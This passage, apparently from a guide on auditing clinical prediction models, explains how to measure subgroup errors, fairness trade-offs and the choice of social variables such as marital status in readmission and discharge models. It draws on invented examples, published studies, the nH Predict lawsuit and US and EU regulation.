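A model of on-time discharge gives everyone in the richer area a score of 0.90 and everyone in the poorer area 0.60. A model of delay gives 0.10 in the richer area and 0.40 in the poorer one. Without postcode, each model gives all 40 patients the same score, so the hospital picks at random and takes, on average, ten from each area. For the last two columns of the table, we assume that a case manager prevents half of the delays among the patients they see.

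| Who gets the 20 places | Delayed patients reached | Delays left, richer area | Delays left, poorer area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance of on-time discharge | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Random choice, without postcode | 5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Highest chance of delay | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The two postcode models contain the same information, are both perfectly calibrated, and have the same AUC, 0.70. Pairing each of the 30 on-time patients with each of the ten delayed patients gives 300 pairs. Postcode ranks 144 of them correctly and 24 wrongly, and the other 132 are ties, which count half, so the AUC is 210/300. Choosing patients at random has an AUC of 0.5 but reaches more than twice as many delayed patients as the model of on-time discharge.

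The best rule also depends on whether case managers can prevent the delays. If delays in the poorer area come from a shortage of nursing-home beds, case managers may be able to prevent few of them. Let a be the share of delays that case managers can prevent in the richer area and b the share in the poorer area. The first rule prevents 2a delays and the third prevents 8b, so the third is better whenever b is more than a quarter of a.

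Postcode is a crude guide even when the hospital uses it to find patients whose discharge will be delayed. Under the third rule, 12 of the 20 places go to patients who would have left on time without one, and the two delayed patients in the richer area don't get a place. A nurse who asked all 40 patients about transport, equipment and help at home might find most of the ten who need a case manager.

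Clinics face a similar choice when they predict who will miss an appointment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that patients without a car miss 40% of their visits, and a clinic books two of them into each slot. Both will turn up 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and one of them will have to wait. The clinic books patients with cars one to a slot, so they avoid this wait. Double-booking leaves fewer slots empty, but the people who wait are those who came despite having no car. If the wait puts them off their next visit, the model will look even more accurate. The clinic could instead use the same score to offer a reminder call or a lift. An auditor of a no-show model should therefore measure waiting times by group as well as the number of empty slots.

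### The subgroup audit

Once the auditor knows what the score triggers, the next task is to measure its errors in each group. Besides calibration, two error rates cover most of what a hospital needs:

- The missed-case rate is the share of patients with the event whom the model did not flag. Statisticians call it the false negative rate.
- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of patients without the event whom the model flagged.

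Calibration is the usual starting point. A model at the University of California, Davis, predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months to help choose patients for care management. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit that compared these predictions with actual outcomes for patients grouped by race, ethnicity, gender and how deprived their area was.

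The table below shows part of an invented audit by marital status, for a hypothetical readmission model that does not use marital status as an input. The model flags anyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| | Married | Widowed | Status unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,000 | 1,500 | 200 |
| Readmissions predicted | 560 | 216 | 27 |
| Readmissions observed | 550 | 255 | 30 |
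| Missed cases | 40% (36–44%) | 50% (44–56%) | 50% (33–67%) |
| False alarms | 15% (14–16%) | 15% (13–17%) | 20% (15–27%) |

The model predicts 39 too few readmissions among widowed patients, more than chance would easily explain, and it misses half of those who return. Its missed-case rate is 10 percentage points higher for widowed patients than for married patients, with an interval from 3 to 18. If the score triggers a follow-up call, widowed patients who go on to be readmitted are less likely than married ones to get it. Patients with unknown marital status have the same missed-case rate as widowed patients, but only 30 of them returned, so their rate could be anywhere from 28 points worse to 8 points better than that of married patients. The auditor should report this group's result as uncertain and should not merge the group with another.

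The precision of a missed-case rate depends on the number of events in the group, which is usually far smaller than the number of patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between missed-case rates of 40% and 50%, an auditor needs about 390 readmissions in each group. At the Texas hospitals' 12.7% readmission rate, that means roughly 3,000 patients per group. Many hospitals will have to combine several years of data. If patients can appear more than once, the auditor should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole patients, because two admissions of the same person are not independent.

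The other fields need the same table. Errors in an area measure of SES usually make a gap look smaller than it is, and the auditor still has to compare insurance groups within narrow age bands. Race categories that combine several small populations can hide a problem in one of them. Combinations of fields also need checking, because a model might work well for widowed patients overall and for Medicaid patients overall but badly for widowed patients on Medicaid. Each added combination brings smaller groups and more chance differences, so it is best to choose the most important comparisons before looking at the results.

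*Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) describes a practical way to make that choice. Stanford Health Care was considering a tool, called SendOff in the paper, to identify older patients at high risk of readmission so that a programme could support them after discharge. The researchers interviewed members of the team proposing the tool, a vendor representative and two physicians who might use it, and held a focus group with four patients. They asked, among other things, whether any groups were more likely than others to be harmed. The interviews identified four groups at risk from this tool, and 11 across the three tools in the study. Most of the 11 were socioeconomic or clinical groups, which an audit limited to race and sex would have missed.

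### Why the measures conflict

When groups have different event rates, a model usually cannot be well calibrated in every group and also miss the same share of cases and raise the same share of false alarms in each, although a hospital might reasonably want all three.

Another invented model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 40%, and is exactly right on average for both kinds of patient in both areas. The hospital flags everyone with a 40% risk.

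| | Poorer area | Richer area |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 40% risk | 500 | 200 |
| Patients at 10% risk | 500 | 800 |
| Readmissions | 250 | 160 |
| Flagged patients who return | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Missed cases | 50 of 250 (20%) | 80 of 160 (50%) |
| False alarms | 300 of 750 (40%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |

Flagged patients in both areas have a 40% chance of readmission, but the model misses a much larger share of readmissions in the richer area and raises many more false alarms in the poorer one. This happens because more of the richer area's readmissions occur among its many low-risk patients.

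The hospital could try to equalise missed cases by also flagging 480 of the richer area's low-risk patients at random. This would catch 48 more readmissions there and bring missed cases down to 20%. But the false-alarm rate in the richer area would rise to 66%, and only 19% of its flagged patients would be readmitted, compared with 40% in the poorer area.

A short formula shows why no clever choice of threshold can avoid this. Let p be the event rate in a group, V the share of flagged patients who have the event, and M the missed-case rate. In a group of N patients, the model correctly flags Np(1 − M) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − V)/V false alarms. Dividing the false alarms by the N(1 − p) patients without the event gives:

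False-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M)

If two groups have the same V and the same M but a different p, their false-alarm rates must differ, unless the model's flags are never wrong or it catches no true cases. In the example, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 1/3 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for the poorer area and 0.19 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.14 for the richer one.

The hospital therefore has to decide which errors matter most, and this depends on what the score triggers:

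| What a high score triggers | Error that costs the patient most |
|---|---|
| A follow-up call or home visit | A missed case, because the patient gets no help |
| Double-booking for a likely no-show | A false alarm, because the patient arrives and has to wait |
| Loss of a rehabilitation place because of a poor predicted recovery | A false alarm, because the patient could have recovered |

When the number of places is fixed, a false alarm also takes a place from someone who would have benefited from it. Chin suggests hospitals can adjust thresholds so that groups receive an equal share of the help, although legal duties may limit using different thresholds for different groups. An equal share is also a poor goal when one group has much greater need. In the case-manager example, the even split reached three fewer delayed patients than sending everyone to the poorer area.

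In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) defend algorithms that work better for traditionally disadvantaged patients than for others, even though the resulting decisions would be unfair by the standard measures. They argue that moral evaluation should not centre on the fairness of the algorithm's decisions. Their argument is a useful warning against closing a gap by making the model worse for the group it serves best. Hospitals still need the measures, because without them they won't know which patients the model is missing.

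### A mortality model that triggers palliative care

An audit of a real model found much the same pattern as in the invented one. *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk* (Teeple, Chivers and colleagues, 2023) examined a tool that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within six months. The tool is meant to prompt a consultation with palliative-care specialists, who treat symptoms and help seriously ill patients decide what care they want. The data covered 58,464 stays by 41,327 adults at three urban hospitals in 2017.

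| Measure | Black patients compared with non-Hispanic White patients | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5.1 points higher | 4.4 to 5.9 |
| False alarms | 6.0 points lower | 5.2 to 6.7 |
| Missed deaths | 4.9 points higher | 2.3 to 7.8 |

Among patients who died within six months, the model missed about 49 more Black patients than White patients per 1,000. The researchers found a similar pattern for patients who were Hispanic, younger, on Medicaid or without recorded insurance, or living in low-SES zip codes. They did not compare patients by marital status.

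The model was more accurate for Black patients even though it was more likely to miss those who were dying, because most hospital patients survive the next six months. If 8% of each group died, the model would raise about 55 fewer false alarms among 1,000 Black patients than among 1,000 White patients, but miss about four more deaths. It would therefore classify 51 more Black patients correctly, which matches the 5.1-point difference in accuracy. If the score triggers a useful conversation, missing those four patients may matter more than avoiding 55 false alarms.

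The C statistic, the calibration index and the Brier score (the average squared gap between the predicted risk and the outcome) did not differ consistently between groups, so an audit that checked only these three measures would have found nothing to report.

Teeple and colleagues suggest age as a possible mechanism. Younger age had the second-largest effect in the model, and Black patients were younger on average, by about a third of a standard deviation. This would lower their predicted risks, so the model would flag fewer of them, whether or not they were going to die. The explanation is plausible and could hold even if the model is well calibrated. The gap would still matter, because a dying patient of 50 has as much reason to see a palliative-care team as one of 80. Comparing Black and White patients of the same age would show how much of the gap is not explained by age.

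The study measured which patients the model would flag, but not which patients had a consultation or benefited from one. Doctors might refer some of the patients the model misses anyway, and some flagged patients will decline a consultation. Teeple and colleagues call for hospitals to evaluate this clinical impact as well.

The study also illustrates how much data an audit needs. Even with more than 58,000 stays, the interval for missed deaths is over three times as wide as the one for false alarms, because far fewer patients died than survived.

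### How seldom anyone publishes such an audit

*Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2025) reviewed 45 influential papers on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. None of them evaluated a fairness metric, such as equal missed-case rates across groups. Some compared AUC between groups, but AUC was one of the measures that showed no consistent difference in Teeple and colleagues' study. Part of the problem was the data, since in 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers that recorded race or ethnicity, more than half of the study population came from one group.

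The search covered only highly cited papers on two diseases, so readmission models may have a better record, and practice may have improved since the search in November 2023. According to the review, researchers who do calculate fairness metrics usually report a single figure without a measure of uncertainty.

Studies that do check fairness seldom look at administrative variables. Mahamadou and colleagues reviewed 73 health-care AI studies from 2020 to 2024 that assessed fairness between groups:

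| Group compared | Studies, of 73 |
|---|---|
| Sex | 49 |
| Race or ethnicity | 47 |
| Age | 26 |
| Insurance | 6 |
| Income | 5 |
| Education | 5 |
| Marital status | 2 |

These studies came from a search for work on bias mitigation, yet only two of them looked at marital status. Such audits are probably even rarer among ordinary risk models, so a hospital that wants to know how its model treats widowed patients will almost certainly have to find out for itself.

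### nH Predict and nursing care after hospital

The best-known dispute about a discharge prediction concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company. naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave the hospital for Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans through which many Americans receive Medicare benefits. Much of this care takes place in skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and rehabilitation.

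UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool estimates how long a patient in a skilled nursing facility will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and caregiver help they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. It also shows where similar patients went after their stay. The memorandum does not list the inputs, so it is unclear whether they include marital status or living arrangements.

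The same estimate could help or harm a patient. According to UnitedHealth Group, care coordinators use it to arrange home care and safety equipment in time for discharge, and to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs to be in the facility. Coordinators can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to physicians, who the company says base their decisions on each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict.

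Patients and their families dispute this. They allege in a lawsuit that the company used the tool in place of physicians to deny coverage, in breach of its insurance contracts. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims go ahead.

On 9 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* on what evidence the company must hand over. This includes documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, how the company's AI review board oversaw it, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid its care coordinators. The company does not have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code, which the magistrate judge did not consider relevant to the contract claims. The order does not resolve whether nH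 Predict decides coverage.

UnitedHealthcare's rate of refusing admission to skilled nursing facilities more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth in 2020, according to a July 2026 letter to the insurer from two US senators (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). The increase is worrying, but a simple comparison of rates before and after the purchase cannot isolate the prediction tool's effect, because Medicare relaxed some admission rules from March 2020 to May 2023 in response to the pandemic, and some insurers suspended prior authorisation in parts of the country (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024).

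The letter also cites newer findings by federal inspectors, based on requests from June 2024. naviHealth refused skilled nursing admission to nursing-home residents more than three times as often as to other Medicare Advantage members. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the admission denials that patients or their providers appealed. That is strong evidence that many of the original denials were wrong, although people probably appeal the clearest mistakes first. But UnitedHealth Group states that coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023. If so, the 2024 figures reflect naviHealth's other practices, and an audit of the tool would have to examine its remaining use, in reviews of patients already in a facility.

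Such an audit would compare the predicted end of each stay with the date coverage stopped, the patient's condition on that date and the result of any appeal. If coverage tended to stop near the predicted date even for patients who still needed daily skilled care, the prediction would probably be influencing decisions, whoever signed them. The auditor would then repeat the comparison for patients who live alone, because going home too early puts them at the greatest risk.

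As of September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not ruled on the contract claims. In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. Both dates may change, because on 1 September the court let the company amend its answer, gave the plaintiffs' experts another month, and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining deadlines.

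## Deciding whether to keep, replace or remove the variable

An audit can show what a field stands for and which patients the score works poorly for, but the hospital still has to decide whether to keep, replace or remove the field. That decision depends on how the hospital uses the model.

### Five options

| Option | When it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the variable | It corrects errors for a group, and a high score brings help | The model inherits any errors in the field |
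| Replace it with a direct measure | The audit shows what it stands for, and staff can record that instead | Old records lack the new measure |
| Use it only for auditing | It should not affect a patient's score, but the hospital needs to see errors by group | Predictions may stay wrong for some groups |
| Change the label or the intervention | The recorded outcome is biased, or the score triggers the wrong action | It takes new data or a new programme |
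| Remove it and recheck every group | It leaks the outcome, repeats a staff decision, or lowers the scores of patients who need help | Other predictors may reveal the same information |

The decision starts with the label, because a field that does harm under a biased label may be worth keeping under a better one, as the theorem on excluding predictors shows. The University of Chicago's plan for case managers showed that changing the intervention can matter as much as changing the label.

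If a hospital removes a field such as marital status from the model, it should still keep the field in its database, because otherwise nobody can check how the model treats widowed patients. It also has to recheck the model's errors for groups that seem unrelated to the change. The retrained model will put more weight on age, insurance and next of kin, so its errors for Medicaid patients may change even though the insurance field is unchanged.

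### The case for including social variables

A model that lacks information about a real difference in risk will underestimate the risk of the worse-off group. If a high score brings help, that group gets less help than it should. For example, the diabetes model from the research on access to care missed a larger share of new cases among people who struggled to pay for care.

Much of the formal work on this argument concerns race. Coots, Saghafian, Kent and Goel (2025) compared disease risk models with and without race. According to AJMC's *Study Examines the Role of Race in Disease Risk Models*, the models with race made better predictions, but the effect on patients depended on how doctors used those predictions. Including race could help reduce disparities in some circumstances, such as when care is rationed.

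A hypothetical example shows why rationing matters. Suppose a home visit costs $200 and cuts a patient's risk of readmission by a fifth, and the hospital values each prevented readmission at $10,000. A visit to a patient with risk r has an expected net value of $2,000r − $200, so visits are worthwhile above a risk of 10%. If a widowed patient has a true risk of 12% but a model without marital status estimates it at 9%, she gets no visit, and the expected loss is only $40. The loss is small because visits to patients near the threshold have little net value either way, and patients far from it get the same decision from either model.

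Now suppose there are only enough nurses to visit patients with a predicted risk above 30%. A widowed patient with a true risk of 32% and a prediction of 29% misses a visit worth $440. The visit goes to a married patient with a true risk of 29% and a prediction of 31%, for whom it is worth $380. The total loss is $60, but the error has moved nearly all the benefit from one patient to the other. If this happens often, widowed patients lose a great deal while the programme's overall results hardly change.

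### The case for excluding them

Opponents reply that using a variable can carry past inequality into future care. This may have happened in the study of emergency visits, where adding race lowered a model's predictions for Black and Hispanic patients.

The clearest harm from a race adjustment was in kidney care. Doctors use a blood test to calculate eGFR, an estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood. Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*, reports that until 2021 the calculation inflated the result by around 16% to 21% for Black patients. This could hide severe disease and delay a transplant. In the United States, patients who are not on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their eGFR is 20 or lower. A result of 18 would have become at least 20.9 for a Black patient, too high to qualify.

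Laboratories have since moved to an equation without race. A 2023 policy from the national transplant network also required every transplant centre to review its waiting list and submit corrections for Black patients who had lost time (HCPLive, 2026). Oza's headline credits the removal of race with improving access to transplants. Some of the credit probably belongs to the corrections, because a new equation alone would not have restored the time patients had lost.

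Removing race can also lower Black patients' estimated risk. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* describes an older heart-disease calculator that gave Black patients a higher risk than other patients with otherwise equivalent risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe statins to them disproportionately. Lowering these estimates by removing race is an improvement if they were too high, but if they were accurate, some Black patients who would benefit from a statin may no longer be offered one.

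Medicine is nevertheless moving towards excluding race. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), an internist welcomes the PREVENT equations, which estimate cardiovascular risk without race, as a win for health equity.

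These arguments apply only partly to social variables. A nurse can tell what a patient needs from knowing that they have nobody at home or cannot afford medicines, but not from their race. This is a good reason to prefer direct measures of need to race or marital status. In the diabetes study, asking people about their existing conditions narrowed the gap far more than a simple indicator of poor access to care did.

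### Fairer predictions without clearly better outcomes

In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) tested whether fairer predictions led to fairer outcomes. They studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the chance that a feverish child aged 2 to 23 months has a urinary tract infection. If the risk is 2% or higher, UTICalc recommends collecting urine with a catheter, which is uncomfortable. A second calculation adds the urine results and recommends antibiotics if the risk is 5% or higher.

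The 2018 version included a variable for whether the child was Black. The 2022 version replaced it with two clinical variables, whether the child had had a urinary infection before and whether the fever had lasted at least 48 hours.

The researchers built a decision tree with each possible choice and result, such as a catheter followed by a negative urine test. They gave every final outcome a utility, a score for how good it is, and weighted the scores by the outcomes' probabilities to get an expected utility.

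| Measure | 2018 version, with race | 2022 version, without race |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between Black and other children in the share of infections detected | 43.8 points | 14.1 points |
| Children recommended for a catheter | 58.6% | 56.2% |
| Expected utility | 0.9504 | 0.9499 |
| Gap in expected utility between Black and other children | 0.0151 | 0.0068 |

The gap in detection shrank by about 30 percentage points, which was statistically significant. Neither change in expected utility was significant, but many individual recommendations changed. Of 112 Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Of 180 other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

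Anderson and colleagues conclude that hospitals should judge fairness by patients' outcomes as well as by a model's predictions. The principle is sound, but their study is weak evidence that the new version made no difference to children's health, because it bases utilities on medical bills. An emergency visit costs $900, or $1,300 with a catheter, and a missed infection adds only another visit and about $4 of antibiotics. The calculation leaves out pain and lasting kidney damage. Using cost in place of health was also the central problem with the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer's team examined.

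The method also makes a small effect likely, because the researchers adjusted the utility scale so that a catheter was neither better nor worse than waiting at the calculator's own threshold of 2% risk. Changing the decision for a child near that threshold therefore makes little difference, as in the home-visit example. The researchers also calculated expected utilities from each version's own predicted risks, so a version that underestimated a child's risk would also underestimate the harm of missing the infection.

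The comparison cannot isolate the effect of race, because the new version also gained two predictors. An earlier analysis, from 2020, removed race alone, which narrowed the gap in detection but had a negligible effect on the total number of infections diagnosed.

### Why a good predictor can distort a hospital comparison

A nurse choosing which patients to phone needs an accurate risk estimate for each one, whatever the cause of the risk. A regulator comparing hospitals needs to know how much of the risk comes from the hospital, and adjusting for a social variable can hide part of the hospital's contribution.

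Suppose two hospitals each discharge 1,000 patients. Hospital A has 800 poor patients and Hospital B has 200. Poverty raises the risk of readmission by 4 percentage points at either hospital, and worse care at A raises it by another 6 points for everyone:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Readmissions among poor patients | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| Readmissions among other patients | 32 of 200 (16%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
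| All readmissions | 192 | 108 |

A regulator divides each hospital's readmissions by the number it would expect for those patients. A ratio above 1 is worse than expected. The result depends on how the regulator calculates the expected number:

| Adjustment for poverty | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Average rates for poor and other patients across both hospitals | 1.11 | 0.85 |
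| Difference between poor and other patients within each hospital | 1.19 | 0.78 |

Without adjustment, the regulator holds Hospital A responsible for the effects of its patients' poverty as well as for its care. Even if both hospitals gave equally good care, A would have 132 readmissions and B would have 108, giving ratios of 1.10 and 0.90.

The second row has the opposite problem. Poor patients return more often partly because most of them go to A, the worse hospital, so using their average rate as the standard hides some of A's poor care. The third row avoids this by measuring the effect of poverty within each hospital, and it gives the correct answer here. In real data it could still be wrong, for example if hospitals treat their poor patients worse than their other patients.

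None of this affects the bedside model. A poor patient at Hospital A has a 20% risk, and the nurse should see that figure. Similarly, if a hospital sends widowed patients home without arranging help, the nurse's score should include their higher risk, but adjusting the hospital's rating for marital status could excuse its failure to do so.

Adjustment does not always favour providers with disadvantaged patients. Medicare rates dialysis centres by comparing deaths among their patients with the number a formula predicts. Until July 2025, it collected patients' race and ethnicity for this formula on a form completed at the start of treatment. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big impacts* (2026) describes a simulation of removing those data, using records from 6,895 centres between 2017 and 2020. Ratings moved to a better category for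 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients and nearly 22% of those with the most socially disadvantaged patients. About 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved to a worse category.

The formula must have predicted fewer deaths among Black patients than among otherwise similar patients, which set a harder target for centres with many Black patients. Removing race from the formula nearly closed the gap in ratings between centres with more and fewer disadvantaged patients, although the care had not changed. Kalli Koukounas Green, who led the study, warns that patients may choose a centre without knowing that its better rating comes from a change in the formula. Medicare has not yet made clear how it will calculate future ratings.

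### Readmission penalties

The same problem underlies a long dispute over Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program. The programme cuts a hospital's payments by up to 3% if too many patients return within 30 days after treatment for any of six conditions or procedures, including heart failure, pneumonia and hip or knee replacement. Medicare adjusts the expected number of readmissions for patients' age and illnesses but not for their income or marital status.

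Hospitals that serve poor patients objected that they were losing money because of problems they could not control, such as unstable housing, and that the cuts left them less to spend on care. Opponents of adjusting for socioeconomic status replied that it would set a lower standard of care for poor patients and hide worse treatment.

Hospitals themselves appear to account for some of the difference. Krumholz, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hospital-Readmission Risk*, studied patients who had been admitted to two different hospitals for similar diagnoses within a year. The patients were about 2 percentage points more likely to be readmitted after a stay at a hospital in the worst-performing quarter than after a stay at one in the best quarter. Since these were the same patients, lasting differences in income or family support could not explain the gap.

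Congress chose a compromise in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Since October 2018, Medicare has divided hospitals into five groups by the share of their patients who qualify for both Medicare and full Medicaid. It penalises a hospital only if its ratio of readmissions is above the median for its group. The formula for expected readmissions still contains no social variables.

The change moved money towards hospitals with poorer patients. Joynt Maddox, Reidhead and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Stratification by Dual Enrollment Status With Financial Penalties*, estimated that the change cut total penalties by about $22 million for the fifth of hospitals with the most patients enrolled in both Medicare and Medicaid, and raised them by about $12 million for the fifth with the fewest. The study measured penalties, so it does not show whether patients got better care.

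Grouping can also hide poor care that is common within a group. If most hospitals with many poor patients gave worse care, as the invented Hospital A does, the median for their group would be high and a hospital like A would look average. A regulator could publish the ungrouped ratio as well, so patients can still see the difference.

### What US law requires in December 2026

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include paper tools such as triage flowcharts as well as software.

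The rule does not forbid inputs that measure any of the six protected characteristics, but hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use them. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

Marital status, income and insurance are not on the list, so using them does not by itself trigger the duty to identify a tool. But most readmission models also use age or sex, which do trigger it, and the general ban covers every tool. Some discharge-planning fields may also fall on the list, since a record that a patient cannot walk unaided could be a measure of disability.

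Under a separate provision, 45 CFR 92.208, a hospital deciding who can have access to a programme must not take a patient's sex into account when applying a rule about marital, parental or family status. A programme could therefore give priority to all widowed patients but not to widowers alone. Marriage was linked to a larger survival benefit for men in the cancer research, and a flexible model that includes both sex and marital status could learn to score widows and widowers differently without anyone choosing this. If the hospital uses such a score to decide who gets a place, it should check for that pattern and take legal advice.

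Both provisions are still law, although a federal court in Mississippi struck out parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025. According to HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026), the court removed section 92.208 only to the extent that it covered gender identity. Section 92.210 is not among the provisions listed in the notice, and HHS states that the rest of the rule remains in force.

Hospitals are about to lose a different safeguard, the federal certification rules that require sellers of certified record software to disclose how its predictive tools work. Many hospitals buy their readmission scores as part of this software. Since January 2025, users have had access to 31 "source attributes" for each tool, such as its developer, training data, validation and known limits. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of specific demographic data and of social determinants of health among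 these attributes, which gives an auditor a first indication of whether a purchased score relies on social information.

A new rule, HTI-5, removes these disclosures and the duty on developers to manage the risks of their tools. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a report to Congress on the rule, gives its effective date as 28 December 2026, with some parts following on 1 January 2027, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

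According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the federal health-IT office proposed removing the disclosures, arguing that clinicians rarely opened them during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy and oversee software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the disclosures to a nutrition label.

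The commenters have the better argument about audits. Section 92.210 still requires a hospital to try to find out whether a model's inputs measure a protected characteristic, which is hard to do if the hospital cannot see them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every update. An auditor should also ask for the full list of predictors and when each becomes available.

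### European law and reporting standards

The EU AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. A score that guides the care of individual patients may well count as high-risk. Its developer would then have to manage risks throughout the product's life, examine the training data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination, keep technical documentation and logs, and give hospitals enough information to interpret and oversee the output.

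As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as August 2028. Under strict conditions, the Act also lets developers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, even if the model itself never uses the data. This provision is especially relevant to variables kept only for auditing.

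Two research standards cover much of what an audit record needs. One is TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction models. Researchers who follow it explain how they chose their initial predictors, define each one, and state how and when they measured it. They also report what they did about fairness and how well the model performs in key subgroups.

PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge a model's quality and risk of bias. Its questions about predictors cover whether researchers defined and assessed them the same way for all patients, whether they did so without knowing the outcome, and whether each predictor would be available when the model is used. A discharge code added a week after the patient leaves fails the last question if the model is used at discharge. Marital status passes that question but may fail the first if one hospital records unmarried partners as married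 and another records them as single. These questions do not establish whether a variable is fair for a hospital to use.

### A completed audit record

The following record is for a hypothetical model that predicts readmission within 30 days. The model runs when a doctor signs the discharge order, and a nurse phones every patient with a predicted risk of 20% or more. The hospital is the one from the invented subgroup audit, where a model without marital status predicted 216 readmissions among widowed patients but 255 occurred.

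To find out what marital status stood for, nurses asked a random sample of 1,600 married and widowed patients whether anyone could help them at home:

| | Readmitted, someone can help | Readmitted, nobody can help |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 108 of 1,080 (10%) | 24 of 120 (20%) |
| Widowed | 24 of 200 (12%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |

Overall, 17% of widowed patients returned, compared with 11% of married ones. If widowed patients had help as often as married patients, their rate would be about 13% (0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 22%). Help at home therefore accounts for roughly four points of the six-point difference, and age may explain some of the rest.

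| Marital status | Finding |
|---|---|
| Origin | Registration staff ask for legal status at admission |
| Timing | Available when the model runs; blanks stay "unknown" and are never filled from later stays |
| What it stands for | Mostly help at home, and probably age |
| Test results | Adding it raises the AUC from 0.70 to 0.71 and predicted readmissions among widowed patients from 216 to 252 |
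| Effect on groups | Missed cases fall from 50% to 42% for widowed patients and rise from 40% to 42% for married ones; false alarms among widowed patients rise from 15% to 19%; results for "unknown" are too uncertain to judge |
| Decision | Keep for one year, for phone calls only; ask every patient about help at home, then retrain with the answers and test whether marital status still adds anything |
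| What would reopen it | Any other use of the score, a change in how staff record the field, or a missed-case gap above 5 points |

The hospital accepts the extra false alarms because each one leads only to a short phone call. If the score decided who lost a rehabilitation place, the same false alarms would be a reason to remove the field.

The discharge-planning record covers three fields, because they have different origins and need different decisions:

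| Discharge planning | Status code | Case-manager referral | Walking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Coder, for billing | Nurse who is worried about a patient | Physiotherapist, for every patient |
| Timing | After discharge | Before the model runs | Second day of the stay |
| What it stands for | Destination, and sometimes a planned readmission | Staff concern | Frailty |
| Test results | AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.73 without it | AUC falls from 0.73 to 0.71 without it | AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.69 without it |
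| Effect on groups | Not tested, because the field is leakage | Lowers scores for patients who need an interpreter | No clear difference in errors |
| Decision | Remove | Remove from the model; keep for audits | Keep |
| What would reopen it | Nothing, while coding follows discharge | Automatic referral for every patient, or a new use for the score | Staff starting to test only some patients |

Removing the referral was the hardest of these decisions, since it is a legitimate predictor that was available in time. The auditor looked at the 1,000 patients with the highest scores from each version of the model. With the referral included, 400 of them were readmitted, compared with 380 without it. But case managers already phone their own patients after discharge. Although the model without the referral was less accurate overall, its high-scoring group included 217 readmitted patients who had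 no case manager and would not otherwise have been called, compared with 140 for the model with the referral.

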